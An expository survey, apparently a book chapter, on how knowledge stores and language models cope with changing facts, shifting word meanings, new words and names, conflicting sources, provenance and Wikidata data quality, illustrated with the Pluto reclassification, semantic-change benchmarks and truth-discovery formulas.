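Other temporal problems of ontologies don't arise in a language model. A model can process "in 1887" in any sentence, so nobody has to choose a method of attaching dates to facts or rewrite rules to fit that method. The undecidability of some temporal logics doesn't affect a model either, but only because a model has no guarantee of finding every valid conclusion.

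Missing dates are a problem for both knowledge stores and language models. An old web page that names Adams as chief executive has the same problem as a Wikidata statement without an end date, and someone still has to find out when he left. The time when a fact was recorded is harder to preserve in a model than in a store. A developer can keep an old version of the whole model and check what it would have answered in 2024, but the weights don't record when training introduced a particular error or removed it.

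A single event can also make many facts out of date. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged 63 provinces and cities into 34, and uses places that the reform left unchanged as a control. After such a reform, the editors of an ontology may have to update thousands of statements, but they can run a query to list every statement that mentions an abolished province, whereas the developer of a language model has no way to list the weights that need to change.

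## Changed meanings and new words

When Vietnam merged its provinces, many facts about places changed, but "province" kept its meaning. On 24 August 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union changed the definition of "planet". Pluto stayed the same, but the statement that it is a planet became false.

Astronomers had a list of nine planets but no official definition of a planet when the discovery of Eris, which looked slightly larger than Pluto, forced them to decide whether to add a tenth. Under the definition they adopted, a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto shares its neighbourhood with many other icy bodies, so it became a "dwarf planet".

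### Statements about Pluto before and after 2006

Suppose a store from 2005 contains these statements:

| Statement | Under the 2006 definition |
|---|---|
| Pluto takes about 248 years to orbit the Sun | still true |
| Pluto is a planet | false |
| The solar system has nine planets | false |
| Clyde Tombaugh discovered a planet in 1930 | false, though true in the older sense |

The statement that Pluto is a planet is true of the traditional class and false of the International Astronomical Union's, but both classes have the label "planet". The most accurate remedy is to give each class its own identifier. Pluto then belongs to the first class but not the second, and neither fact needs a date. However, somebody has to go through every rule and query that mentions planets and choose a class for each. An editor could instead give the statement an end date, as for a president who leaves office,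 but that would record a change in Pluto that never happened. Deleting the statement would treat it as a mistake, although an astronomer who called Pluto a planet in 1990 was correct by the definition then in use.

The label "dwarf planet" is also misleading, because it sounds like a kind of planet. IAU members considered calling the eight planets "classical planets", which would have allowed dwarf planets to count as planets too, but voted against it. If an editor takes the label literally and adds the triple (dwarf planet, subclass of, planet), a reasoner will classify Pluto as a planet again, along with Eris and Ceres.

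### Labels, definitions and members

Researchers call such shifts concept drift. In 2011 Shenghui Wang, Stefan Schlobach and Michel Klein separated three parts of a class that can change:

| Part | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Label | In 2022 the World Health Organization renamed monkeypox "mpox" |
| Definition | In 2006 the IAU required planets to have cleared their orbits |
| Members | In 2013 Croatia became a member state of the European Union |

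A concept's label, definition or members can change without the others changing. In 2019 the kilogram got a new definition based on a physical constant instead of a metal cylinder near Paris, and nobody had to correct a stored weight. The definition and members of "planet" changed but the label stayed the same, so a person reading the label couldn't tell that anything had changed.

A change in meaning may also have no effect on a reasoner's output. Many ontologies keep their definitions as text for people to read, and editing that text doesn't alter any inference. A store could display the IAU's definition of "planet" beside a list of planets that still includes Pluto.

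### Versions, retired identifiers and mappings

Ontology editors manage these changes by publishing numbered or dated versions. OWL lets them record which version a new one replaces and whether the two are compatible, but a reasoner draws no conclusions from these notes. Editors can also deprecate an identifier, marking it as retired without deleting it, so that programs can still read old data.

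The Gene Ontology, which biologists use to describe what genes do, handles changes in meaning sensibly by attaching each identifier to a definition rather than a name. Editors can improve a name without changing the identifier, but if they change the meaning, they retire the identifier and create a new one. A retired term can point to a single replacement, which a program can adopt automatically, or to several terms that a person should consider.

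Mappings work badly when a class splits. In October 2015, American hospitals moved from about 14,000 diagnosis codes to nearly 70,000. The old codes for a broken arm didn't record which arm, but many of the new ones do. A program can convert a new record to an old code, but even a better mapping language wouldn't let it convert a 2014 record to the right new code, because nobody entered that detail.

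### How a new release changes old results

A common way to interpret a genetic experiment is to ask whether the genes it picked out share a function more often than chance would predict. Suppose there are N genes in all and K of them have a particular Gene Ontology term. If an experiment picks out n genes, the probability that at least k of them have the term by chance is

p = Σ C(K, i) · C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n),

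where the sum runs over every possible i from k upwards and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

In an invented example, an experiment picks out 100 of 20,000 genes. In an old release of the ontology, 200 genes have the term "immune response", including 5 of the 100. We would expect 1 by chance, and p is about 0.003, so the experiment seems to show a link to immunity. In a newer release, 600 genes have the term, including 6 of the 100. We would now expect 3 by chance, and p is about 0.08, which most researchers would not report as a finding.

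In 2018 Aurelie Tomczak and colleagues repeated 104 analyses of diseases with Gene Ontology releases from over a decade, and found low consistency between the results from early and recent releases. In 2016 Lina Wadi and colleagues reviewed about 3,900 publications and found that 67% cited outdated software, which recovered only 26% of the processes and pathways found with current data. Much of the difference came from biologists learning more about genes, so these figures don't isolate the effect of redefined classes. They do show that an analysis is hard to interpret without the release date of its data. Tomczak's team could measure the problem only because the Gene Ontology keeps its old releases.

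### Aligning word vectors from different periods

An ontology reflects a change of meaning only after an editor has noticed it. Vectors trained on text can reveal a change that nobody has recorded, because they depend on how people use a word. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) trained a separate set of static vectors on text from each decade across two centuries.

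The sets are not directly comparable. Rotating all the vectors together leaves the training objective unchanged, so each set ends up with its own arbitrary axes. Let W₁ and W₂ be tables from two decades, with one column for each word. Hamilton and colleagues look for the rotation R that brings the first table as close as possible to the second:

R = argmin ‖QW₁ − W₂‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I.

Any Q that meets the condition preserves every length and angle, though it may include a reflection. The singular value decomposition W₂W₁ᵀ = UΣVᵀ gives the solution directly as R = UVᵀ. The change in a word is the cosine distance between its rotated old vector and its new one, 1 − cos(Rw₁, w₂).

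"Broadcast" once meant scattering seed. Here are some invented vectors for it and two words that kept their meanings:

| Word | Early vector | Early vector after rotation | Late vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| scatter | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| transmit | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| broadcast | (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.9) | (−0.9, 0.1) |

Without the rotation, "scatter" would seem to have changed completely. With it, "scatter" and "transmit" each have a distance of 0, and "broadcast" has a distance of 0.78 because it has moved from "scatter" to "transmit". The alignment needs stable words, so it works only if most words keep their meanings, which *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) states as an assumption.

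On the largest English collection, word2vec vectors moved in the right direction for every known shift in the test. Finding shifts without a list of known ones was harder. Of the ten words whose vectors moved most between the 1900s and the 1990s, seven had really changed meaning. "Romance" was on the list because some scanned novels included advertisements. Another method's results included "male", which had kept its meaning but now appeared in discussions of gender equality.

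A word's vector can change because the word's meaning has changed, because the world has changed, or because the vector was learned from different texts. The vector for "Pluto" could shift after astronomers reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet in 2006, although the name still refers to the same object. An ontology can distinguish these cases if an editor has worked out which one applies.

### The 2020 competition on changed meanings

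*SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) describes a competition in which 33 teams tried to detect changed words in English, German, Latin and Swedish. To produce the answers, people judged how closely pairs of uses were related, and a program grouped the uses into senses. If P and Q are the shares of each sense in the earlier and later period, and M is their average, the degree of change is

√(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)),

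which runs from 0 to 1. The German noun "Eintagsfliege", a mayfly or a passing fad, scored 0.66. One of its main senses went from 12 sampled uses to 85 and the other from 45 to 6. It had neither gained nor lost a sense, so an inventory of senses would have looked the same in both periods.

The teams had to rank words by how much their meanings had changed. The scores below are rank correlations, where 1 means the right order and 0 means no relation to it. The two later systems use contextual vectors and come from *CALE* (2025).

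| System | English | German | Swedish | Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner in 2020 (static vectors) | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| XL-LEXEME | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| CALE, built on XL-LEXEME | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

The later tests included more words in three of the languages, so the comparison is rough. In 2020 static vectors clearly beat contextual ones, which surprised the organisers. The later systems start from a contextual model and train it further to judge whether two uses of a word have the same meaning. They then average the distances between every early use of a word and every late one. They need no rotation, because the same model produces all the vectors. On Latin the later systems did much worse than the 2020 winner, perhaps because the winner had trained its vectors on the Latin texts themselves.

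### Language models as judges of change

Generative models do not yet measure change better than these specialised ones. Fedorova, Kutuzov and Cadenas Delascio (2026), in *Preference Optimization Improves Definition Generation*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to write a definition for each use of a word, then compared the definitions from two periods. Their best score on the English words was 0.586, compared with 0.768 for contextual vectors. Because there were only 37 words, the true score for the definitions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.76.

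Definitions let a reader see which meaning appeared or vanished. But the models word the same meaning in different ways, and a program then counts each wording as a new sense. In the data used to check this, people distinguished 1.49 senses per word, while the two models produced 1.79 and 2.47. Training the models to prefer uniform wording lowered their figures only to 1.76 and 2.36.

Zichert and Simons (2026), in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, describe models like BERT as central to measurement, and chat models as more useful for extracting information and helping with interpretation. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) had three language models judge how terms from astrophysics and language processing had shifted, and found their judgments informative but too unstable to replace experts. The experts agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the models.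 The three models were small or old by current standards, so stronger ones may do better.

The 2020 answers are an imperfect standard. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, found truncated sentences, scanning errors and verbs labelled as nouns in the data. They also object that the data represents change as separate senses appearing, disappearing or becoming more common, although meanings often shift gradually. The German word "Seminar" was counted as having neither gained nor lost a sense, but they found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from a university department towards the courses the department teaches.

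Explicit categories can still help detect changes in meaning. *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026) labelled uses of words with frames, which are types of situation such as buying or travelling, and tracked how often each frame occurred. This detected change better than many static and contextual vector models, and the frames made the reason for each result easy to understand. The method can work as long as the situations themselves don't change.

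### Finding changes that nobody has listed

Historians and dictionary editors usually don't start with a list of words they suspect have changed in meaning. In *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025) tested several methods for finding such words on a forum for Liverpool Football Club supporters. People checked the 15 words each method ranked highest, and for most methods, fewer than half had changed in meaning. The researchers excluded names such as "Torres", whose contexts changed when the player left for Chelsea.

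Automatic sense detection can save dictionary editors time even when many of its suggestions are wrong. In *Automatic Non-recorded Sense Detection for Swedish through Word Sense Induction* (2025), Schlechtweg, Sköldberg and colleagues took 1,175 words that have only one sense in the Swedish Academy's dictionary and used a program to cluster 25 recent uses of each by meaning. The program found more than one cluster for 219 words. Lexicographers checked 153 of these and found that 87 had a sense missing from the dictionary. They also checked 21 words with a single cluster and found no missing senses. One of the missing senses was "showcase" for "skyltfönster" (shop window), as when a hockey team is a good showcase for its town.

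Earlier experiments showed that clusters of vectors are a poor guide to how many senses a word has. Here an editor uses them only to decide where to look, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. The editor still decides whether the new use deserves an entry, and users wait for the next edition. The dictionary's 2021 edition was due for an update in early 2026.

### Facts that have no symbol

A store with E things and R relations can hold at most E × R × E different triples, none of which can include a thing or relation missing from its lists. Ciletti (2026), in *Inspicio*, gives the example of the Latin "consul", which has no fitting entry in Open English Wordnet, so anyone labelling the word in a Latin text has to invent an entry or leave it without one.

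The formalism lets anyone create a new identifier. The difficulty is getting people to agree on one and use it. In early 2020 the World Health Organization assigned a code to COVID-19, but American hospitals could not use it until 1 April. Until then they used one code for the illness, such as pneumonia, and another for "other coronavirus". A researcher who counts early cases from these codes can't be sure which virus each patient had.

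The time it takes to add a new symbol depends on its kind. Anyone can create a Wikidata item within a minute, but a new relation needs a public proposal and support from other editors, because it affects how everyone records facts. This review prevents editors from creating duplicate relations.

Once an editor adds a symbol to an ontology, the ontology can use it immediately. If the editor states that COVID-19 is a kind of viral infection, every rule about viral infections applies to it and every query for viral infections includes it, without the editor having to collect thousands of examples first.

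One way to avoid the wait is to create nodes from text when somebody asks about them. Grainger, AlJadda and colleagues (2016), in *The Semantic Knowledge Graph*, built such a system for a job-search company. It links two terms if they occur in the same documents, and scores the link by

z = (y − np) / √(np(1 − p)),

where n documents contain the first term, y of them also contain the second, and p is the second term's share of all documents. If 500 advertisements mention Java and 2% of all advertisements mention Hadoop, we would expect 10 to mention both. If 40 do, z is about 9.6, a very strong link. A new product gets links as soon as advertisers mention it, but the score doesn't state how the two terms are related.

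### Keeping the relation as text

Open information extraction records relations in the source's own words. TextRunner, which Michele Banko and colleagues introduced in 2007, extracted triples such as ("Edison", "invented", "the phonograph") from 9 million web pages. Nobody has to list the relations in advance, so a newly coined verb works as well as an old one.

Without an agreed schema, a store has no way to identify triples that state the same fact. "Works for", "is employed by" and "has a job at" are three unrelated strings, so a query for one misses the others. A single phrase such as "runs" may also describe either a manager or an athlete. Everyone who queries the store has to deal with this variation because the builders skipped the work of agreeing on a schema.

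In 2013 Sebastian Riedel and colleagues proposed universal schema, which combines such phrases with the relations of an existing ontology. It arranges them in one table, with a row for each pair of things:

| Pair | "professor at" (text) | "lectures at" (text) | employer (ontology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Oxford | yes | yes | yes |
| Novak, Yale | yes | | yes |
| Diaz, Lima | | yes | ? |

Training gives each row p a vector v_p and each column r a vector u_r. In the simplest version, the probability that a cell is true is σ(v_p · u_r), where σ is the same function as in word2vec. Columns that are true of the same pairs get similar vectors, so the program can estimate from "lectures at" that the employer relation probably holds between Diaz and Lima. It can also use phrases that have no matching relation in the ontology.

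The method improves on both approaches it combines, but its results are guesses. It might infer that a university employs someone who lectures there, when the person could be a visiting lecturer. The original version also couldn't handle a pair of entities that was absent from training, because the pair had no row and therefore no vector. Later versions compute the vector from the phrases that connect the pair, so they can handle new pairs.

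### Graph embeddings and newcomers

Embeddings trained on a knowledge graph have the same gap. TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues published in 2013, stores one vector for each thing and each relation. It adjusts them so that h + r is close to t for every true triple (h, r, t). Training reduces

Σ max(0, γ + ‖h + r − t‖ − ‖h′ + r − t′‖),

where (h′, r, t′) is a false triple made by replacing one of the things at random, and γ is the margin by which the true triple should fit better.

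If Chile is at (1, 2) and "capital" is the step (0, 3), then Santiago should be near (1, 5). To guess a missing capital, a program adds the step to the country's vector and looks for the nearest city. If South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, was not in the training data, it has no vector, and giving it a random one would produce a random guess.

A program can estimate the missing vector from known facts. If a new town is located in Chile, its vector should be Chile's minus the step for "located in". But this places every new town in Chile at the same point. Other models compute a new thing's vector from a written description or from the pattern of links around it. One of them, ULTRA, from 2023, works on graphs whose things and relations are all new to it. These models avoid TransE's difficulty with new things, which came from storing a fixed vector for each thing, but they still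 need some text or links about the new thing.

### How a language model reads a new word

Word2vec has no vector for a word that was missing from its training text. Language models avoid this by splitting unfamiliar words into smaller tokens. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often.

Suppose the text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters "e" and "s" occur together nine times, so the method joins them into "es". It then joins "es" and "t" into "est", "l" and "o" into "lo", and "lo" and "w" into "low". The word "lowest" does not occur in the text, but the program can now write it as "low" and "est". Many models start from bytes, the 256 units in which computers store text, so they can split any string in any script.

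A model can process any string it has tokens for, but the tokens don't always indicate what the string means. They are a good guide to the meaning of "lowest", but not to that of "gapbunssa", Korean slang for a sudden awkward silence, because it keeps only one syllable from each of three words.

### Tests with new words

NEO-BENCH, an early large test that Jonathan Zheng, Alan Ritter and Wei Xu published in 2024, used about 2,500 recent English words. Replacing a single older word in a sentence with a new one nearly halved the quality of translations.

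Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 new Korean words and dated each by its earliest known use. This let them separate words from before and after each model's training cutoff. The figures below are the percentages of words that a model defined correctly:

| Model | Word alone, before cutoff | Word alone, after cutoff | With one example sentence, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1 | 7.1 | 31.6 |
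| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8 | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5 | 19.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9 | 25.8 | 51.8 |
| Average of 13 commercial models | 34.7 | 11.1 | 31.2 |

The models could work out some words from their parts. They did best on official terms, most of which are strings of ordinary nouns, and worst on colloquial ones, half of which are blends or abbreviations. Giving them one example sentence raised their scores by about 20 points. When the task was only to choose which of four expressions fitted a gap in a sentence, the commercial models were right 83% of the time, even on words from after their cutoffs. So a model can often use a word sensibly without being able to define it.

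Scores before the cutoff are also low, partly because many of these words are rare and little text covers the recent ones. The five models that Kim and colleagues followed over time correctly defined only 13% to 30% of the words from the cutoff year. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human rater 81% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Web search helped but did not eliminate the gap.

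Results in Chinese are similar in kind. The best of 18 models in *CNeo-Bench* (2026) defined 67.7% of the new expressions correctly. Models could often explain a disguised expression but failed to give its original form.

The Korean tests largely omit old words with new meanings. Both Kim and colleagues and *KoNeoBench* (2026) exclude them because it is hard to establish when a new meaning began. These words may be harder for a model than new words, since nothing in their tokens marks the meaning as new and their old uses dominate the training text.

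A language model can learn a new word from an example sentence in its prompt, but it can use what it learned only while the sentence remains there. Adding a word to an ontology takes longer, but the word is then available to every user.

### Names that are missing from the graph

A program that links text to a knowledge graph has to recognise when a name refers to something the graph doesn't contain. The usual method scores each candidate entry and returns "none" if the best score is below a threshold. This works for a new company with an unusual name. But if the company is called Santiago, several candidates will score well, and the program may record the company's profits under a city.

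Language models also mistake existing entities for new ones. GPT-5.4-mini often did this when a keyword search missed the right entity. The model's input looks the same whether the search missed the entity or the entity doesn't exist, so a program should search again before it creates a new identifier.

A new entity can still be harder to recognise even after it has been added to the graph with an identifier and a description. In 2022 Klim Zaporojets and colleagues tested linking programs, which are now old, on Wikipedia pages from 2013 to 2022. Accuracy fell by up to 17.9% on entities that had gained a page after the programs were trained, compared with 3.1% on entities that had pages throughout.

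If the graph really lacks an entity, the program also has to determine which mentions refer to that same entity. It should create one identifier for a new company mentioned in ten articles, but separate identifiers for two new companies with the same name. It has to do this before the graph contains any facts about these companies.

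## Sources and contradictions in ontologies

Once a new company has an identifier, anyone can publish facts about it. Suppose a business register lists 350 employees and the company's website lists 500. A program that merges the two datasets produces the triples (company, employees, 350) and (company, employees, 500). A query returns both numbers, and neither triple includes its source.

### Triples without a speaker

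Someone who hears that a company has 500 employees usually knows who said so and can take the source into account. An RDF triple has no field for its source, so the same triple stands for both "the company has 500 employees" and "the company's website says that it has 500 employees". An RDF graph is a set, so if a hundred other sites publish the same triple, the merged graph contains it only once and doesn't record how many sites agree.

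Under RDF's formal semantics, the conclusions that follow from a graph don't depend on who published it, so a reasoner treats a prankster's triples the same way as a ministry's. Peter Patel-Schneider, a logician who has worked on W3C's ontology standards, wrote in an August 2025 message about RDF 1.2 that the semantics defines the facts that a graph asserts.

RDF 1.2 can record a claim without asserting it, but somebody has to choose that longer form, and companies publish their headcounts as facts.

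### Doctorow's objections to self-description

The Semantic Web needed publishers to describe their own pages accurately. The writer Cory Doctorow called this a pipe dream in *Metacrap* (2001), the same year the Semantic Web's founders announced their plan. He lists seven obstacles to reliable metadata, meaning descriptions of data such as a page's title or a product's price.

Descriptions can be unreliable because people are dishonest or careless. Sellers compete for attention, so some will lie if it brings customers. Other people don't bother to describe their files at all. Even people with money at stake make mistakes. A search for "plam" on eBay found nine listings for "Plam Pilots", a misspelling that hid these handheld computers from most buyers. People also misreport their own behaviour. When American families kept viewing records for the ratings company Nielsen, the results favoured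 *Masterpiece Theater* and *Sesame Street*, but set-top boxes later recorded very different tastes.

Doctorow also denied that a schema could be neutral. A company that makes efficient washing machines would classify them first by energy consumption, and one that makes showy machines would start with colour.

He trusted evidence that people leave without trying to describe anything more, such as the links that Google counted to judge a page's reputation. Those links became less reliable once publishers understood how Google used them and began to buy links and build networks of sites that linked to each other.

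In *The Semantic Web: Two Decades On*, Aidan Hogan notes that reasoners assume their input is true, so the risk of error grows with each step in a chain of inferences, and dishonest publishers can exploit that assumption. But he also points to the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT, which shows that experts can agree on detailed definitions if they are willing and organised. Schema.org likewise shows that publishers will describe their pages if search engines reward them with more eye-catching results.

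That reward also gives people a reason to lie. In 2019 Google stopped showing star ratings that businesses had published about themselves on their own sites. Doctorow's argument is therefore still strong against pages that describe themselves, but it is weaker against curated ontologies, where the person who enters a fact seldom profits from it and others check the work. The Gene Ontology, for example, gives each statement about a gene an evidence code, which distinguishes laboratory experiments from computer predictions.

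### How one contradiction spreads

Honest publishers can contradict each other too. Here are three statements that different people might reasonably add to an ontology:

1. Monaco is a city.
2. Monaco is a country.
3. Nothing is both a city and a country.

In classical logic, these three statements imply every sentence, including "Elvis Presley was king of France". Statement 2 implies that Monaco is a country or Elvis was king of France, since an "or" sentence needs only one true part. Statements 1 and 3 imply that Monaco is not a country, so the other part must be true, and Elvis was king of France.

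The same result follows from the definition of entailment. No interpretation makes all three statements true, so none can make them true and the conclusion false. Logicians call this explosion. In practice, an OWL reasoner usually reports that the ontology is inconsistent and stops answering questions, even those unrelated to Monaco.

The three statements form a minimal conflicting set because they can't all be true, but any two of them can. Deleting any one restores consistency, but logic alone can't determine which one is wrong. The number of choices also grows quickly, since twenty separate conflicts of this size can be repaired in 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) ways by deleting one statement from each.

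The smallest repair that makes a knowledge graph satisfy its rules may not be the correct one. *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (2026) tests repair programs by damaging a correct graph and checking whether they recover it. In one example, the correct repair has to add a missing airflow unit and its connection points, which takes more edits than the smallest repair.

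A program can avoid choosing between repairs by accepting only the conclusions that every repair supports. Designers usually trust the rules and repair only the facts, so Monaco has two possible repairs, one that keeps "city" and one that keeps "country". If every city and every country is a place, both repairs support the conclusion that Monaco is a place. But checking every repair can be very slow. Domenico Lembo and colleagues showed in 2010 that the problem is coNP-complete even for simple description logics, so no known method is fast in every case. A faster version deletes every fact involved in a conflict and reasons from the rest, but it loses the conclusion that Monaco is a place.

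In both versions, a vandal can stop the program from accepting a true triple, however good its source, by adding a false one that contradicts it.

Cyc's builders gave up on making all its knowledge consistent. They divided it into contexts called microtheories, each of which only has to be internally consistent. A context for the everyday world can include the statement that vampires don't exist, while a context for Bram Stoker's novel includes the statement that Dracula is a vampire. Guha, who developed the formal theory for Cyc, wrote ist(c, p) to mean that p is true in context c. Contexts can inherit statements from more general contexts, so nobody has to repeat for each novel that people have parents.

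Using contexts in Cyc creates more work for people. Somebody has to choose a context for every statement and decide what that context inherits, and every query has to specify a context. If each source has its own context, Cyc can represent which site a claim came from, but it needs another way to decide which site is right.

The table shows which conclusions each approach supports, given the rules that cities and countries are places:

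| Approach | Monaco is a city | Monaco is a place | Elvis was king of France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic, all statements kept | yes | yes | yes |
| Delete "Monaco is a country" | yes | yes | no |
| Accept what every repair supports | no | yes | no |
| Delete both facts, then reason | no | no | no |
| Separate contexts for travel and diplomacy | in travel only | in both | no |

Hogan also mentions paraconsistent logics, which prevent explosion by weakening the rules of inference. Many of them don't allow the last step of the proof about Elvis, but then people can't use that step in sound arguments either.

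### Provenance records

Provenance is the record of where a statement came from and who made it. W3C has had a standard vocabulary for it, PROV-O, since 2013. Its three main classes are entities, the activities that produce them, and the agents responsible. For example, the register's figure of 350 could be an entity, the company's annual filing could be the activity that produced it, and the accountant who filed it could be the agent.

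Chethan (2026), in *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs*, explains that tracking the origin of every triple is precise but takes more space, so many systems keep one provenance record for each thing instead. If a machine's temperature and repair history come from different systems, that single record may not show which system supplied which fact. Chethan also notes that a provenance record can't confirm that the data is correct, since it may trace a temperature reading to a faulty sensor.

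Provenance records are also triples, so a dishonest publisher can falsify them too. A digital signature can prove who published a graph, but not that its contents are true. Provenance records are most useful after someone discovers a bad source, because a query can then find every statement that came from it.

### References and ranks in Wikidata

Wikidata attaches sources to individual statements. Its policy requires a reference for nearly every statement, with exceptions for common knowledge, such as that the Sun is a star, and for facts that can be checked in the thing described, such as who wrote a Harry Potter book.

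Contradictory statements can stay in Wikidata if both have references. Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021) write in *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* that this shifts the argument from whether a claim is true to whether its sources are relevant and reliable. It is also meant to reduce edit wars, in which editors repeatedly undo each other's changes.

Each statement has one of three ranks: preferred, normal or deprecated. Editors can use ranks to show a preference among conflicting statements, for instance to separate current facts from historical ones (Schmelzeisen, 2021, *Wikidated 1.0*). They can also add a qualifier that gives the reason for a preferred or deprecated rank.

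Many programs read only the "truthy" statements, which are the preferred ones for a given thing and relation or, if there are none, the normal ones. If editors mark the register's figure of 350 employees as preferred, such a program never gets the figure of 500. If both statements have normal rank, it gets both without their references, as in the merged graph at the start.

Deprecation keeps a record of rejected statements. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) found 10 million deprecated statements, including one that Pluto is a planet. It also found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed since 2014 and not restored. Many of the removed statements were not errors. For example, editors had replaced "Pamela C Rasmussen" with "Pamela C. Rasmussen".

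### The quality of references

*RQSS* (2024) found that more than 73% of Wikidata's statements had at least one reference. It scored samples of references on 34 measures, such as whether links work, and the average was 0.58 out of 1. The references scored well on accuracy and availability, but worse on completeness and verifiability.

A reference is useful only if it supports its statement. Amaral and colleagues checked references in six languages, using programs for some and five paid workers for each of the others. About 92% of the references supported their statements, but only 67% came from sources that were reliable under Wikipedia's guidelines. The share from reliable sources was 95% for Dutch and 91% for English but 52% for Japanese, largely because many Japanese references pointed to Wikipedia.

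References that record only an import from another Wikimedia project add little, and *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for measuring how well Wikidata describes a thing, ignores them. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) found that in 1,500 Wikipedia articles about people, about 27% of the claims in the main text had no support in the cited sources that the researchers could download, which suggests that ignoring such references is sensible. Wikidata also supplies facts for Wikipedia's summary boxes, so a statement can pass from one site to the other and back and appear to have a source.

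### Vandalism and broken rules

In 2017 a vandal changed Bulgaria's national anthem in Wikidata to the pop song "Despacito", and Siri gave that answer to iPhone users who asked for the anthem. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes the case and reports that Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for people to check.

*Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) describes a program that detects vandalism. The paper mostly counted an edit as vandalism if other editors had reversed it, which is an imperfect sign. It reviewed reversed edits by users without trusted status, and judged 68% to be deliberate vandalism and 92% to be damaging. Only 1% of the edits that nobody had reversed were vandalism.

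Trokhymovych and colleagues' detector of bad Wikidata edits turns each edit into text and uses a language model to assess it. Volunteers would have to review 29% of all edits to catch 99% of the bad ones with this detector, compared with 55% with Wikidata's existing detector.

Wikidata also has rules, called constraints, that flag suspicious statements. Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*, counted violations in 2019 and 2023. The last column shows how many of the violations that disappeared did so at least partly because editors deleted the rule:

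| Rule | 2019 | 2023 | Rule deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject belongs to an allowed class | 3.1 million | 34.3 million | 0.9% |
| There is only one value | 2.8 million | 95 million | 73% |
| The statement doesn't conflict with certain others | 175,000 | 1.8 million | 74% |
| The relation holds in both directions | 3.7 million | 253,000 | 0% |

Wikidata had more statements in 2023, and most new violations came from new rules, so the increases don't mean that it became ten times less accurate. One new rule, which required a language for official websites, produced much of a batch of 1.8 million violations.

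Flagged statements can also be true. A statement about Max, the dog in the film *The Mask*, broke a rule because the relation "notable work" didn't allow individual animals as subjects. Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026) give this example in *WiCleanData* and report about 6 million class violations, though their count is probably not comparable with Ferranti and colleagues'. Peng and colleagues simplified Wikidata's classes and rules automatically, then deleted every fact that still broke a rule. This guaranteed consistency but removed 7% of the facts, some of them presumably true.

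A single mistake in an ontology can cause thousands of contradictions. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) reports 10,037,375 violations in which a thing or class belonged to two classes that editors had declared to have no members in common. It traces them to 14,480 classes where the conflicts began. At least 10,656 of those classes were in conflict because Wikidata used "gene" for both a sequence of information, which is abstract, and a physical molecule. Removing the links that make "gene" abstract would fix the conflicts in all of these classes. In other cases, the rule itself was wrong. For example, one rule prevented a vehicle from being both a watercraft and an aircraft, although seaplanes are both.

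About 9.95 million of these violations are things that belong to both classes. The rest are classes, which cause no contradiction as long as they have no members. In classical logic, a single thing that belonged to both classes would make every sentence follow. Wikidata avoids this because it stores such rules as ordinary statements and draws no inferences from them. Outside programs list the violations, and volunteers decide how to handle them. The work is slow, and WikidataCon's *A Call to Improve the Wikidata Ontology* (2025) says that finding and fixing such problems gets less attention than adding new classes.

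### Weighing sources by their accuracy

Truth discovery programs try to work out which value is right by weighing the sources. In 2009 Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava published a simple way to do it. Suppose that a question has one true answer and n false ones. A source of accuracy A gives the true answer with probability A and each false answer with probability (1 − A)/n. A value is therefore nA/(1 − A) times as likely to come from this source if it is true as if it is false. These ratios multiply for independent sources, so their logarithms add:

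score(v) = Σ ln(nA/(1 − A)),

where the sum runs over the sources that state v. A value that nobody states scores 0. If all values are equally likely beforehand, the probability of each is proportional to e raised to its score.

Suppose that n is 10, the business register has an accuracy of 0.9, and two news sites with accuracies of 0.6 report 500 employees:

| | Score for 350 | Score for 500 | Probability of 350 | Probability of 500 |
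|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sites are independent | 4.50 | 5.42 | 28% | 69% |
| One news site copied the other | 4.50 | 2.71 | 79% | 13% |

Two mediocre sources can outweigh a good one if they are independent, but not if one copied the other. Programs can look for copying by checking whether sources share mistakes. If each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, two independent sources that are each 80% accurate will both give the right answer 64% of the time, but the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 10). A few identical errors are therefore much better evidence of copying than hundreds of identical correct answers.

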